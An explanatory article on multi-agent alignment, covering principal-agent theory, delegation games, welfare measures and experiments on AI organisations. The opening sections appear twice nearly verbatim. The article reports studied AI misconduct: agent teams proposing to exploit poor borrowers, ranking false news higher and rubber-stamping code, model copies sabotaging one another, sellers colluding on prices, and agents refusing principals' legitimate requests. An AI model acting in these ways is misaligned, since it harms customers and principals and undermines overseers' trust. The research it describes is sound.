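# Aligning the goals of many interacting agents, from individuals to institutions

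## Many principals, many agents and several levels

Multi-agent alignment is the problem of getting many AI systems, acting for different people and organisations, to produce results that are good for the group. It grew out of AI alignment, which tries to make an AI system do what its user or developer wants, and it draws on economics, game theory and the study of voting. Research on a single system with a single user can assume that one person's wishes define success. When several people share a system, or systems acting for different people interact, those people's wishes can conflict, and it is no longer obvious whose should count or by how much.

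AI systems already commonly act for one person while talking to another. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products that dispute a customer's phone bill, call small businesses to ask about prices, or book restaurant tables.

### Principals, agents and levels

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent is a system, usually an AI, that chooses actions on behalf of one or more principals. Economists use the same terms for employers and employees, or shareholders and managers, and have a theory of why such delegation goes wrong. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) explains that a difference in aims alone does not cause trouble. An employer who knows everything her employee knows can, at least in theory, write a contract that makes serving her in his interest. Problems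 arise when she cannot watch him work, judge his abilities before hiring him, or prove to a court what he did. LaCroix argues that AI adds another source of failure because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly, so the agent may pursue the wrong thing even when nothing is hidden.

Suppose a firm runs one AI assistant for everybody. Staff ask it to draft reports, managers ask it to arrange meetings, and customers ask it where their orders are. They are all its principals, and they want different things. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built tests around cases like this. In one, the chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new model and announce the halt to the company, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog. In another, the assistant guards a salary database. The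 head of human resources is allowed to see the total wage bill, but an engineer who asks about possible pay cuts is not.

Some people who talk to the assistant are counterparties rather than principals, such as a supplier haggling over a price, and their interests may conflict with the firm's. In Li and Shi's example, an agent is selling a used car for someone who will accept $12,000 but has told it to keep that secret. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent reveals it. An agent that refused every request would never leak the price, but it would also be useless to the seller. Li and Shi tested 13 models for both leaking and refusing too much. Nine failed in fewer than a fifth of trials, while three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing their own principal's legitimate requests. (Li works for a company that sells such agents, and language models did much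 of the scoring.) A principal can also become a counterparty, as when a customer who has asked the firm's assistant to trace a parcel then asks for a refund that the firm would rather not pay.

Some people never talk to the assistant, such as residents of a street that the firm's delivery vans now use as a short cut. LaCroix would count them among the possible principals because the system affects them. The narrower definition excludes them, though they still have a stake in the result. Brookings' *Aligned with whom?* distinguishes direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups, including people who suffer harms they never agreed to.

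A collective objective is a standard for judging whether an outcome is better or worse for a whole group. The firm might use its profit, or the average satisfaction of everyone the assistant serves. Parties can agree on such a standard and still disagree about what it requires. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earthquake after which the agents of a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid together. All four want effective delivery, but that doesn't settle where the first plane should land. The charity wants aid to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down.

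A level is a scale at which we can ascribe goals, such as a person, a team, a firm or a state. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) distinguishes individual, organisational, national and global levels, and stresses that they influence each other. A firm's policy affects what its staff ask of the assistant, and the policy in turn depends partly on what the staff will tolerate.

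### The four cases

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on catastrophic risks from AI, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders who delegate and the number of AI systems they delegate to.

Most work on alignment addresses the case of one principal and one agent, which is already difficult. The principal has to understand what the agent will do, tell it what to do, and be able to stop it when instructions fail.

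When the same principal has many agents, there is still only one set of wishes to serve, but the new difficulty is dividing work among systems that each have only part of the information. Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when information flows freely inside each one but only narrowly between them. A standard mathematical model of this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several agents observe different things, act separately and receive one common reward. Real agents may not fully share a reward. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers a supervising agent that hands subtasks to specialist agents and combines their answers. The supervisor cannot see everything the specialists do, and a specialist with its own objective may report selectively, which gives the supervisor the same problem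 an employer has with an employee.

With many principals and one agent, somebody has to decide how to trade one person's wishes against another's. Yang and colleagues write the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) measures how good the action is for person *i* and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. Some actions are off limits whatever the sum, such as showing salaries to someone without permission. The formula leaves open where the weights come from, and the tests supply the answer in advance: in the dispute between the chief executive and the engineer, higher authority wins. Even so, conflict lowered performance in nearly all of the 26 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed; for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 the fall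 was from 86% to 62%. The best model at scheduling meetings, where each person reveals availability bit by bit, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. These figures measure obedience to a given ranking of people. Yang and colleagues say plainly that they do not recommend seniority as the rule for real firms.

When many principals each have their own agents, there may be nobody who can supply a ranking. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for such encounters, describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents work on the same program. Alice's agent starts fixing a security bug in the login code just as Bob's agent starts reorganising the same files. A single owner of both agents could settle the conflict, but neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The agents may overwrite each other's work, or produce a merged program that looks plausible but is internally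 inconsistent. There is also less trust, since agents with different owners may follow different safety policies or have reasons to misreport what they have done.

The number of principals depends on the level at which one counts them. Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as a single stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one human, but they do not specify when an institution meets that condition. For example, a supplier's agent may safely treat a firm as one customer with one budget, but the firm's own assistant cannot, because the chief executive and the engineer give it instructions separately.

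Critch and Krueger also argue that the simple case of one stakeholder and one system does not last. Once a stakeholder can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may disagree about its use, and both the creators and their rivals will have reasons to make more such systems. They call this the multiplicity thesis. I think its premises are ordinary commercial ones.

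## Many principals, many agents and several levels

Multi-agent alignment is the problem of getting many AI systems, which act for many people and organisations, to produce results that are good for the whole group. It grew out of AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its user or developer wants, and draws on economics, game theory and the study of voting. Work on a single system with a single user can assume that one person's wishes define success. When several people or organisations share a system, or their separate systems interact, their wishes can conflict, and it is no longer obvious whose should count or by how much.

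It is already common for an AI system to act for one person while talking to another. For example, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products that dispute a customer's phone bill, call small businesses to ask about prices, or book restaurant tables.

### Principals, agents and levels

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent is a system, usually an AI, that chooses actions on behalf of one or more principals. Economists use the same terms for employers and employees, or shareholders and managers, and have a theory of why such delegation goes wrong. LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that different aims cause trouble when the employer also cannot watch the employee work, cannot judge his abilities before she hires him, or cannot prove to a court what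 he did. If she knew everything he knows, she could in theory write a contract that makes it in his interest to serve her, even though their aims differ. LaCroix argues that delegation to an AI can also fail because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly, so the agent may pursue the wrong thing even when nothing is hidden.

Suppose a firm runs one AI assistant for everyone. Staff ask it to draft reports, managers ask it to arrange meetings, and customers ask it where their orders are. All of them are its principals, and they want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, built tests around cases like this. In one, the chief executive tells the assistant to stop developing a new model and draft an announcement to the company, while an engineer asks it to keep developing the model and post updates to a personal blog. In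 another, the assistant controls access to a salary database. The head of human resources is allowed to see the total wage bill, but an engineer asking about possible pay cuts is not.

Not everyone who talks to the assistant is a principal. A supplier haggling over a price is a counterparty, whose interests may conflict with the firm's. Li and Shi give the example of an agent selling a used car. The seller will accept $12,000 but has told the agent not to reveal this. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent tells them. An agent that refused every request would never leak the price, but it would be useless to the seller. Li and Shi tested 13 models for both leaking and refusing too much. Nine failed in fewer than a fifth of trials, while three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. (Li works for a company that sells such agents, and language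 models did much of the scoring.) A principal can also become a counterparty. A customer who asks the firm's assistant to trace a parcel is a principal for that task, but becomes a counterparty when asking for a refund that the firm would rather not pay.

The assistant also affects people who never talk to it, such as the residents of a street that the firm's delivery vans now use as a short cut. LaCroix would count them among the possible principals for that reason. On the narrower definition they are not principals, though they still have a stake in the result. Brookings' *Aligned with whom?* distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups, including any harm to outsiders.

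A collective objective is a standard for judging whether one outcome is better than another for a whole group. The firm might use its profit, or the average satisfaction of everyone the assistant serves. Parties can agree on such a standard and still disagree about what it requires. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical earthquake after which the agents of a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid together. All four want effective delivery, but the charity wants aid to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Their shared goal therefore doesn't determine where the first plane should land.

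A level is a scale at which one can ascribe goals, such as that of a person, a team, a firm or a state. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, distinguish individual, organisational, national and global levels, and hold that the levels influence one another. For example, a firm's policy affects what its staff ask of the assistant, and the policy in turn depends on what the staff will tolerate.

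### The four cases

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on catastrophic risks from AI, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation by how many human stakeholders delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to.

Most work on alignment addresses the case of one principal and one agent, and even this case is difficult. The principal has to understand what the agent will do, tell it what to do, and be able to stop it when those instructions fail.

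When one principal has many agents, there is still only one set of wishes to serve. The new difficulty is dividing work among systems that each have only part of the relevant information. Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when information flows freely inside each one but only narrowly between them. A standard mathematical model of this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several agents observe different things, act separately and receive one common reward. Real agents may not fully share a goal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers a supervising agent that hands subtasks to specialist agents and combines their answers. The supervisor cannot see everything the specialists do, and a specialist with its own objective may report selectively, so the supervisor can face the same problem with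 its specialists that an employer faces with employees.

With many principals and one agent, somebody has to decide how to trade one person's wishes against another's. Yang and colleagues write the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) measures how good the action is for person *i* and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. Some actions are off limits whatever the sum, such as showing salaries to someone without permission. The formula leaves open where the weights come from, and the tests supply the answer in advance: when the chief executive and the engineer give conflicting orders, higher authority wins. Even so, conflict lowered performance in nearly all of the 26 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed; for Claude Haiku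 4.5 the fall was from 86% to 62%. The best model at scheduling meetings, where the agent has to ask people for their availability, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. These figures measure obedience to a given ranking of people, and Yang and colleagues warn against taking seniority as the rule for real firms.

When many principals each have their own agents, there may be nobody who can decide whose goals take priority. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for such cases, describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents work on the same program. Alice's agent begins to fix a security bug in the login code just as Bob's agent starts reorganising the same files. A single owner of both agents could settle the conflict, but neither Alice nor Bob has authority over the other's agent. The agents may overwrite each other's work or produce a merged program that looks plausible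 but is internally inconsistent. Trust is also harder to establish, since agents with different owners may follow different safety policies or have reasons to misreport what they have done.

The number of principals depends on the level at which one counts. Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as a single stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one human, but they leave open when that condition holds. A supplier's agent can probably treat the firm as one customer with one budget, but the firm's own assistant cannot, because it receives separate instructions from the chief executive and the engineer.

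Critch and Krueger also argue that the simplest case, in which one stakeholder delegates to one powerful system, will not stay simple. Once such delegation is effective, outsiders will want a share in controlling the system, its creators may disagree over its use, and both creators and rivals will have reasons to make more such systems. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Its premises are ordinary commercial ones, and the products on sale today support it. It is less clear whether existing institutions can cope. As a hopeful example, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which states signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. They also cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Whether institutions can cope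 depends heavily on how much time they have to respond, and traders had only minutes during the crash, while diplomats had years to address the ozone problem.

### Two cars and two routes

Game theory can precisely describe how agents with different goals interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies delegation games, in which each principal hands its decisions to an agent and the agents then interact. In the paper's opening example, two self-driving cars, each with a passenger, choose between route A, a motorway, and route B, along the beach.

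Each car has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the car ranks higher. Route A is worth 6 and route B is worth 2. If both cars take the same route, congestion lowers each car's utility by 3 on A or 2 on B. Each pair in the table lists Car 1's utility first.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
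| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If Car 2 takes A, Car 1 gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If Car 2 takes B, Car 1 gets 6 on A and nothing on B. Route A is better for Car 1 either way, and the same is true for Car 2. So both take A, and each gets 3. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

The total utility at the equilibrium is 6, though one car on each route would give 8. Sourbut and colleagues judge outcomes by average welfare, the sum of the utilities divided by the number of players, which is 3 at the equilibrium and 4 at best. The better arrangement does not last if each car considers only its own utility, because the car on B can go from 2 to 3 by moving to A. This lowers the other car's utility from 6 to 3, but the moving car's utility function does not include that loss.

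An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Among the four outcomes in the table, the equilibrium of 3 each is Pareto-optimal, because any move to 6 and 2 hurts the car that ends up on B. Only the outcome with both cars on B is not Pareto-optimal. (If the cars could take turns on A, each would average 4, and 3 each would no longer be Pareto-optimal either.) Whether the equilibrium counts as a failure therefore depends on the collective objective. It is a failure by average welfare, but someone who cared most about the worse-off car would prefer it to a split that leaves one car with 2.

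Average welfare also depends on the scale used for each car's utilities. Multiplying all of Car 1's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, the equilibrium or the Pareto-optimal outcomes, but it can change which outcome has the highest average. Before the change, the average was the same whichever car got A to itself. Afterwards, it is highest only if Car 1 gets A. Adding up utilities makes sense only if different parties' utilities are on a common scale, and we can't infer that scale from the cars' behaviour.

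All these numbers describe the cars, but the passengers have utility functions of their own. A car might head for the motorway when its passenger wants to go to the sea, or two cars might follow their passengers' wishes and drive into the same jam. Sourbut and colleagues call the first a problem of control and the second a problem of cooperation, and they devise measures for both.

### Three meanings of "without central control"

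Nobody is in charge of the two cars, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that nobody sets the objective, so there is no agreed standard for the group's result. It can mean that nobody computes everyone's actions, so each agent decides for itself based on what it knows. Or it can mean that nobody enforces the result, so an agent can abandon any arrangement as soon as doing so benefits it. The cars lack all three kinds of control, while other systems have only some of them.

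A company with a fleet of delivery robots can set one objective for all of them and still let each robot choose its own actions. Critch and Krueger describe two ways to build such a system. In one, a central process trains all the agents together, and they then act separately. In the other, the agents also learn separately, each adjusting its own behaviour in pursuit of the common goal.

Computing actions centrally does not give anyone the power to enforce them. A traffic service could work out the best split for two cars and assign one to A and the other to B. If it can only advise, the car assigned to B still gains by ignoring the advice.

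Enforcement is also possible when nobody has set a common objective. Under the protocol of Qian and colleagues, Alice's and Bob's agents announce their planned changes before making them. A piece of software called the coordinator compares the plans, reports overlaps and rejects changes based on an outdated version of the files. If a dispute exceeds a time limit, the coordinator blocks further changes to the contested part until someone with authority resolves it. That authority comes from the principals, who may reach an agreement, set a policy beforehand or choose an arbiter. In a trial, three agents reviewing code took a total of 27 seconds with the protocol and 132 seconds when they took turns through a human. The trial measured speed but not whether the principals got what they wanted. The coordinator prevents Alice's and Bob's agents from changing the same code at the same time, but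 it doesn't determine what the program should do.

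## Why well-aligned agents can add up to a badly aligned group

Sourbut and colleagues measure control and cooperation in delegation games, such as the two-car example, by separating what the agents prefer from how competently they pursue it. This gives four measures: individual alignment, individual capability, collective alignment and collective capability. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a high score on one does not restrict the scores on the others.

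### Four measures

The passengers in the example have these utilities, with Car 1's passenger listed first.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The first passenger would most like to have the beach road (B) to herself, while the second would most like an empty motorway (A). Both cars take the motorway, so the passengers get 2 and 3. If Car 1 had taken the beach road, they would have got 4 and 6, the best result for each.

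Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with those of its own principal. Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit, so the first step is to subtract a central value from each utility function and divide by its size. Call the results v̂ᵢ for principal *i* and vᵢ for agent *i*. Then

IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is a measure of size, such as the largest gap on any single outcome. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. Car 2 scores 5/6. Car 1 scores only 1/3, because its passenger's favourite outcome is one that the car rates below average.

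Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best possible response, given what the others do:

ICᵢ = (utility obtained − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

For these cars the motorway is always the better choice, so a car that picks it nine times in ten scores 0.9.

Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match one another. The formula compares each agent with a hypothetical one that cares only about the group's welfare, and whose utility function μ is a weighted average of everyone's:

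CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼmⱼ) ‖μ − vᵢ‖

The weight mᵢ is the size of agent *i*'s utilities before the rescaling, so agents with stronger preferences count for more. The two cars score 1/3. They agree that sharing the beach road is the worst outcome, but each gets its favourite only at the other's expense.

Collective capability is how much of the welfare lost to selfish play the agents manage to recover. Let w\* be the best achievable average welfare, w₀ the welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε the lowest welfare that agents with these individual capabilities could reach by acting separately. The agents have collective capability CC if they always achieve at least

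w_ε + CC × (w\* − w₀)

Two fully competent cars score 0 if they both take the motorway and 1 if they reliably split up, whether through communication, binding commitments or an institution. The definition builds on the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome.

### Perfect agents and poor results

Agents can score perfectly on both individual measures, faithfulness and competence, and still leave their principals with almost none of the welfare they could have had. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. On a scale from 0 to 1, average welfare is x/2 at the only equilibrium and 1 − x/2 at best, where x is a parameter of the game that can be arbitrarily small. If x is 0.02, the principals average 0.01 when they could have averaged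 0.99.

Agents that almost agree can do just as badly. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number and both receive roughly the lower one, with a small bonus for whoever named less. Both want the numbers to be high, so their preferences nearly coincide. But each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest number allowed. As the range of permitted numbers grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

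Small mistakes can also make the outcome much worse. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but in which slightly imperfect agents can settle on nearly the worst outcome. Once one player has made a bad choice, even the other's best response is worth very little, so an agent can respond almost optimally and still end up with almost nothing.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how much the principals can lose. Hats mark the principals' quantities, and *n* is the number of principals:

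ŵ\* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*(w₀ − w_ε) + r\*(1 − CC)(w\* − w₀) + R

The left-hand side is the best average welfare the principals could have had, minus what they actually get. The right-hand side adds up the sources of loss.

| Term | Source of the loss | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents' preferences differ from their principals'; principals with more at stake count for more | Every agent shares its principal's preferences |
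| r\*(w₀ − w_ε) | Agents make individual mistakes | Every agent responds optimally to the others |
| r\*(1 − CC)(w\* − w₀) | Agents fail to improve on selfish play | Agents cooperate fully, or even the worst equilibrium is the best outcome |
| R | Agents weigh the principals' stakes wrongly against one another | The weights are right, or all agents have identical preferences |

K is a constant that depends on how one measures size, and r\* converts the agents' utilities into the principals' units.

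Collective alignment (CA) matters mainly through a separate result, which limits how far the best achievable average welfare can fall below the ideal. The ideal, w₊, is the average welfare if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once, and the shortfall is at most (K Σᵢ mᵢ / n)(1 − CA). For the cars, the ideal is 6 but the best achievable is 4, because they cannot both have the motorway to themselves. For the passengers, who want different roads, both figures are 5, so the conflict in this example comes entirely from the cars.

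Now suppose that the agents are fully capable, both individually and together, and that each shares its principal's preferences. They will maximise the sum of their own utilities, which is Pareto-optimal for the principals but may not give them the highest total. For example, one seat is left on a flight, worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Ann's agent ranks the outcomes as she does but records the seat as worth 3, while Ben's agent records it as worth 2. The agents will give the seat to Ann, so the principals' total is 1 when it could have been 2. The exaggeration doesn't affect the measure of individual alignment, because the rescaling removes it. To guarantee the highest total, every agent's utilities have to be the same multiple of its principal's. So even with perfect agents, somebody has to decide how much each person's stakes count.

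Sourbut and colleagues also simulated randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They held three of the measures at 0.9, moved the fourth from 0 to 1, and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became looser. Because the payoffs were random, we can't infer from the simulations which kind of failure is most common in real systems.

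To use the measures on real systems, an observer would have to estimate them from observations. In tests on 100 random games, estimates of alignment were much more accurate than estimates of capability. An observer who knows how much each party values a sample of outcomes can calculate alignment directly, but capability also depends on outcomes the agents could have achieved but didn't, which can't be observed. The observer also has to watch the agents alone and together, since an agent that performs well alone may cooperate badly. Even then, the method gives only upper limits on capability.

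### The same model alone and in an organisation

Language models don't have known utility functions, so experimenters usually compare behaviour instead, for example by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of agents that run on the same model. The team may behave differently even if the model is safe on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have, and can have dangerous capabilities that none of them has.

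Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, made this comparison on 12 tasks that set a business goal against ethics. (Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models that were their main subject.)

Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy, in which managers, specialists and "interns" emailed one another and a communication director wrote the final proposal. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against wrongdoing. In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. The single agent received the same request and a list of the consultancy's roles, and was told to simulate a discussion among them.

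The other two tasks each went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code. One team had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

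Several language models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7. For business value, they used criteria from consulting competitions, such as innovation and cost savings. For ethics, they used eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The business criteria explicitly penalise proposals for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the scoring creates some of the trade-off between business value and ethics. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues instead ran the code and measured either views and false articles or costs and missed cases of sepsis, depending on the task. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

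With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations on average did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. The bank's request produced one of the largest differences. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested products that would improve their finances. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them automatic refinancing, and it planned how to defend this to regulators.

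Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups of agents on the seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned the top ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap, which was still 2.27 points without the refusals.

Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters had to judge what a proposal would do if a company carried it out, and to ignore reassuring language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the grading models. This is good evidence that the gap isn't only due to the models scoring cautious wording higher. But the raters were not ethics experts, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how often two raters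 would have agreed.

### What went wrong inside the organisations

The transcripts suggest that dividing up the work was part of the problem. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those assigned only to search the web or project revenues usually did the task without objecting. A single agent had to consider the whole request, but when a manager divided it, any constraint left out of a subtask tended to be lost.

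In one run of the news task, the team's system was supposed to minimise misinformation, according to its documentation, but its code ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false. Different agents had written the documentation and the code. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The team's list also drew more views, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million.

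Agents that noticed a problem often failed to change the result. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. If an agent refused to take part, the others worked around it, so the final proposal was less likely to be a refusal. Some agents added warnings or compliance measures to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. Programmers also deferred to each other. One agent that had designed a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation and didn't mention that the two conflicted.

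Shen and colleagues report that simple review-based interventions did not close the gap, but they give no details, and they leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work. In the transcripts, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own, which suggests one reason why review could fail.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most, while the organisation's structure made little difference. A few agents with this instruction in an otherwise well-behaved organisation lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value.

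The choice of model mattered far more than the structure. The table gives the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

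With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent, the gap between the single agent and the team nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, the two became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Training the individual model better can therefore fix the group's behaviour, but not reliably.

Like Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but OpenAI's models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group. GPT-5-mini was often more effective alone, because its agents struggled to send correctly formatted emails. OpenAI didn't train these models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's own published rules and found differences in only some scenarios.

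Shen and colleagues limit their claim to some realistic cases in which a model follows its developer's rules when alone but not in an organisation. An earlier version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported greater misalignment across all settings. The later title added the words "can be". Shen and colleagues also accept that groups might behave better than single agents on other tasks or with other designs. Even with Opus 4.1, some organisations found solutions to the loan and sepsis problems that combined high ethics scores with moderate business scores.

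The results also don't show that perfectly aligned agents formed a misaligned group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that several such experiments did not establish that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The same model attended to ethics when it did the whole job but often ignored ethics when it handled only the financial projections, so its individual alignment may have depended on its role. Applying the four measures to such an organisation would therefore require scoring each agent in its role, because a score for the underlying model could be misleading.

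### Newer models

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes group experiments with some of these newer models, but none that repeat the consultancy and software tasks.

In one experiment, three copies of a model had to translate the same program into three different programming languages. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, disabling accounts, shutting down each other's processes, and disguising their own code as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

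The truces are some evidence that groups can correct their members. Agents often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to settle the matter. But in some runs with Mythos models, one agent had locked the others out before it reversed course. The experiment also doesn't show that a group behaves better than a single agent, which would have had nobody to sabotage.

Groups can also fail to use facts that only one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Something similar happened to the ethical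 objections in the consultancy, although here the agents had no competing business goal. Großmann describes a related study by De Marzo and colleagues in which pressure to conform could push a population of agents towards the opposite of their default opinions.

Copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, so a choice that would do little harm if one agent made it can be ruinous when all of them do. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

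Sometimes agents cooperate at the customers' expense. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight agents sold goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents with no way to talk still matched each other's prices to the penny using the public listings. Each agent served its principal, and together they avoided a price war that would have hurt them all. This would be a success by the four measures, because they include only principals who have agents in the game, which leaves out the customers.

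### Whose goals to count

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment for any population of people and AI systems, so the population can include the customers. The measure is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals on a given subject. If different goals are always incompatible, this is the fraction of pairs with different goals. Four sellers who all want high prices score 0. If we add four customers who want low prices, 16 of the 28 pairs are in conflict, and the score rises to 0.57. A large population divided evenly among *k* mutually incompatible goals scores close to (k − 1)/k.

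Goals can also conflict partially, and people can care about them to different degrees. Each pair then contributes

c × √(w₁w₂)

where c is the probability that the two goals conflict, and w₁ and w₂ are the importance that each member gives to the subject, from 0 to 1. In an example with a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, where the system encourages impulse purchases that the customer later regrets. The average is 0.26. Kierans and colleagues chose the conflict and importance figures themselves, so the example illustrates the method without measuring any real shop.

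This measure needs much less information than collective alignment does, because it requires only goals and their importance, not a utility for every possible outcome. But it doesn't take actions into account, so it can't distinguish two cars that jam the motorway from two that split up. The result also depends heavily on who is included in the population. If every agent in the consultancy pursued the bank's profits, the organisation would score 0 however badly it treated borrowers, unless the population included the borrowers too.

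## Combining individual preferences into one collective objective

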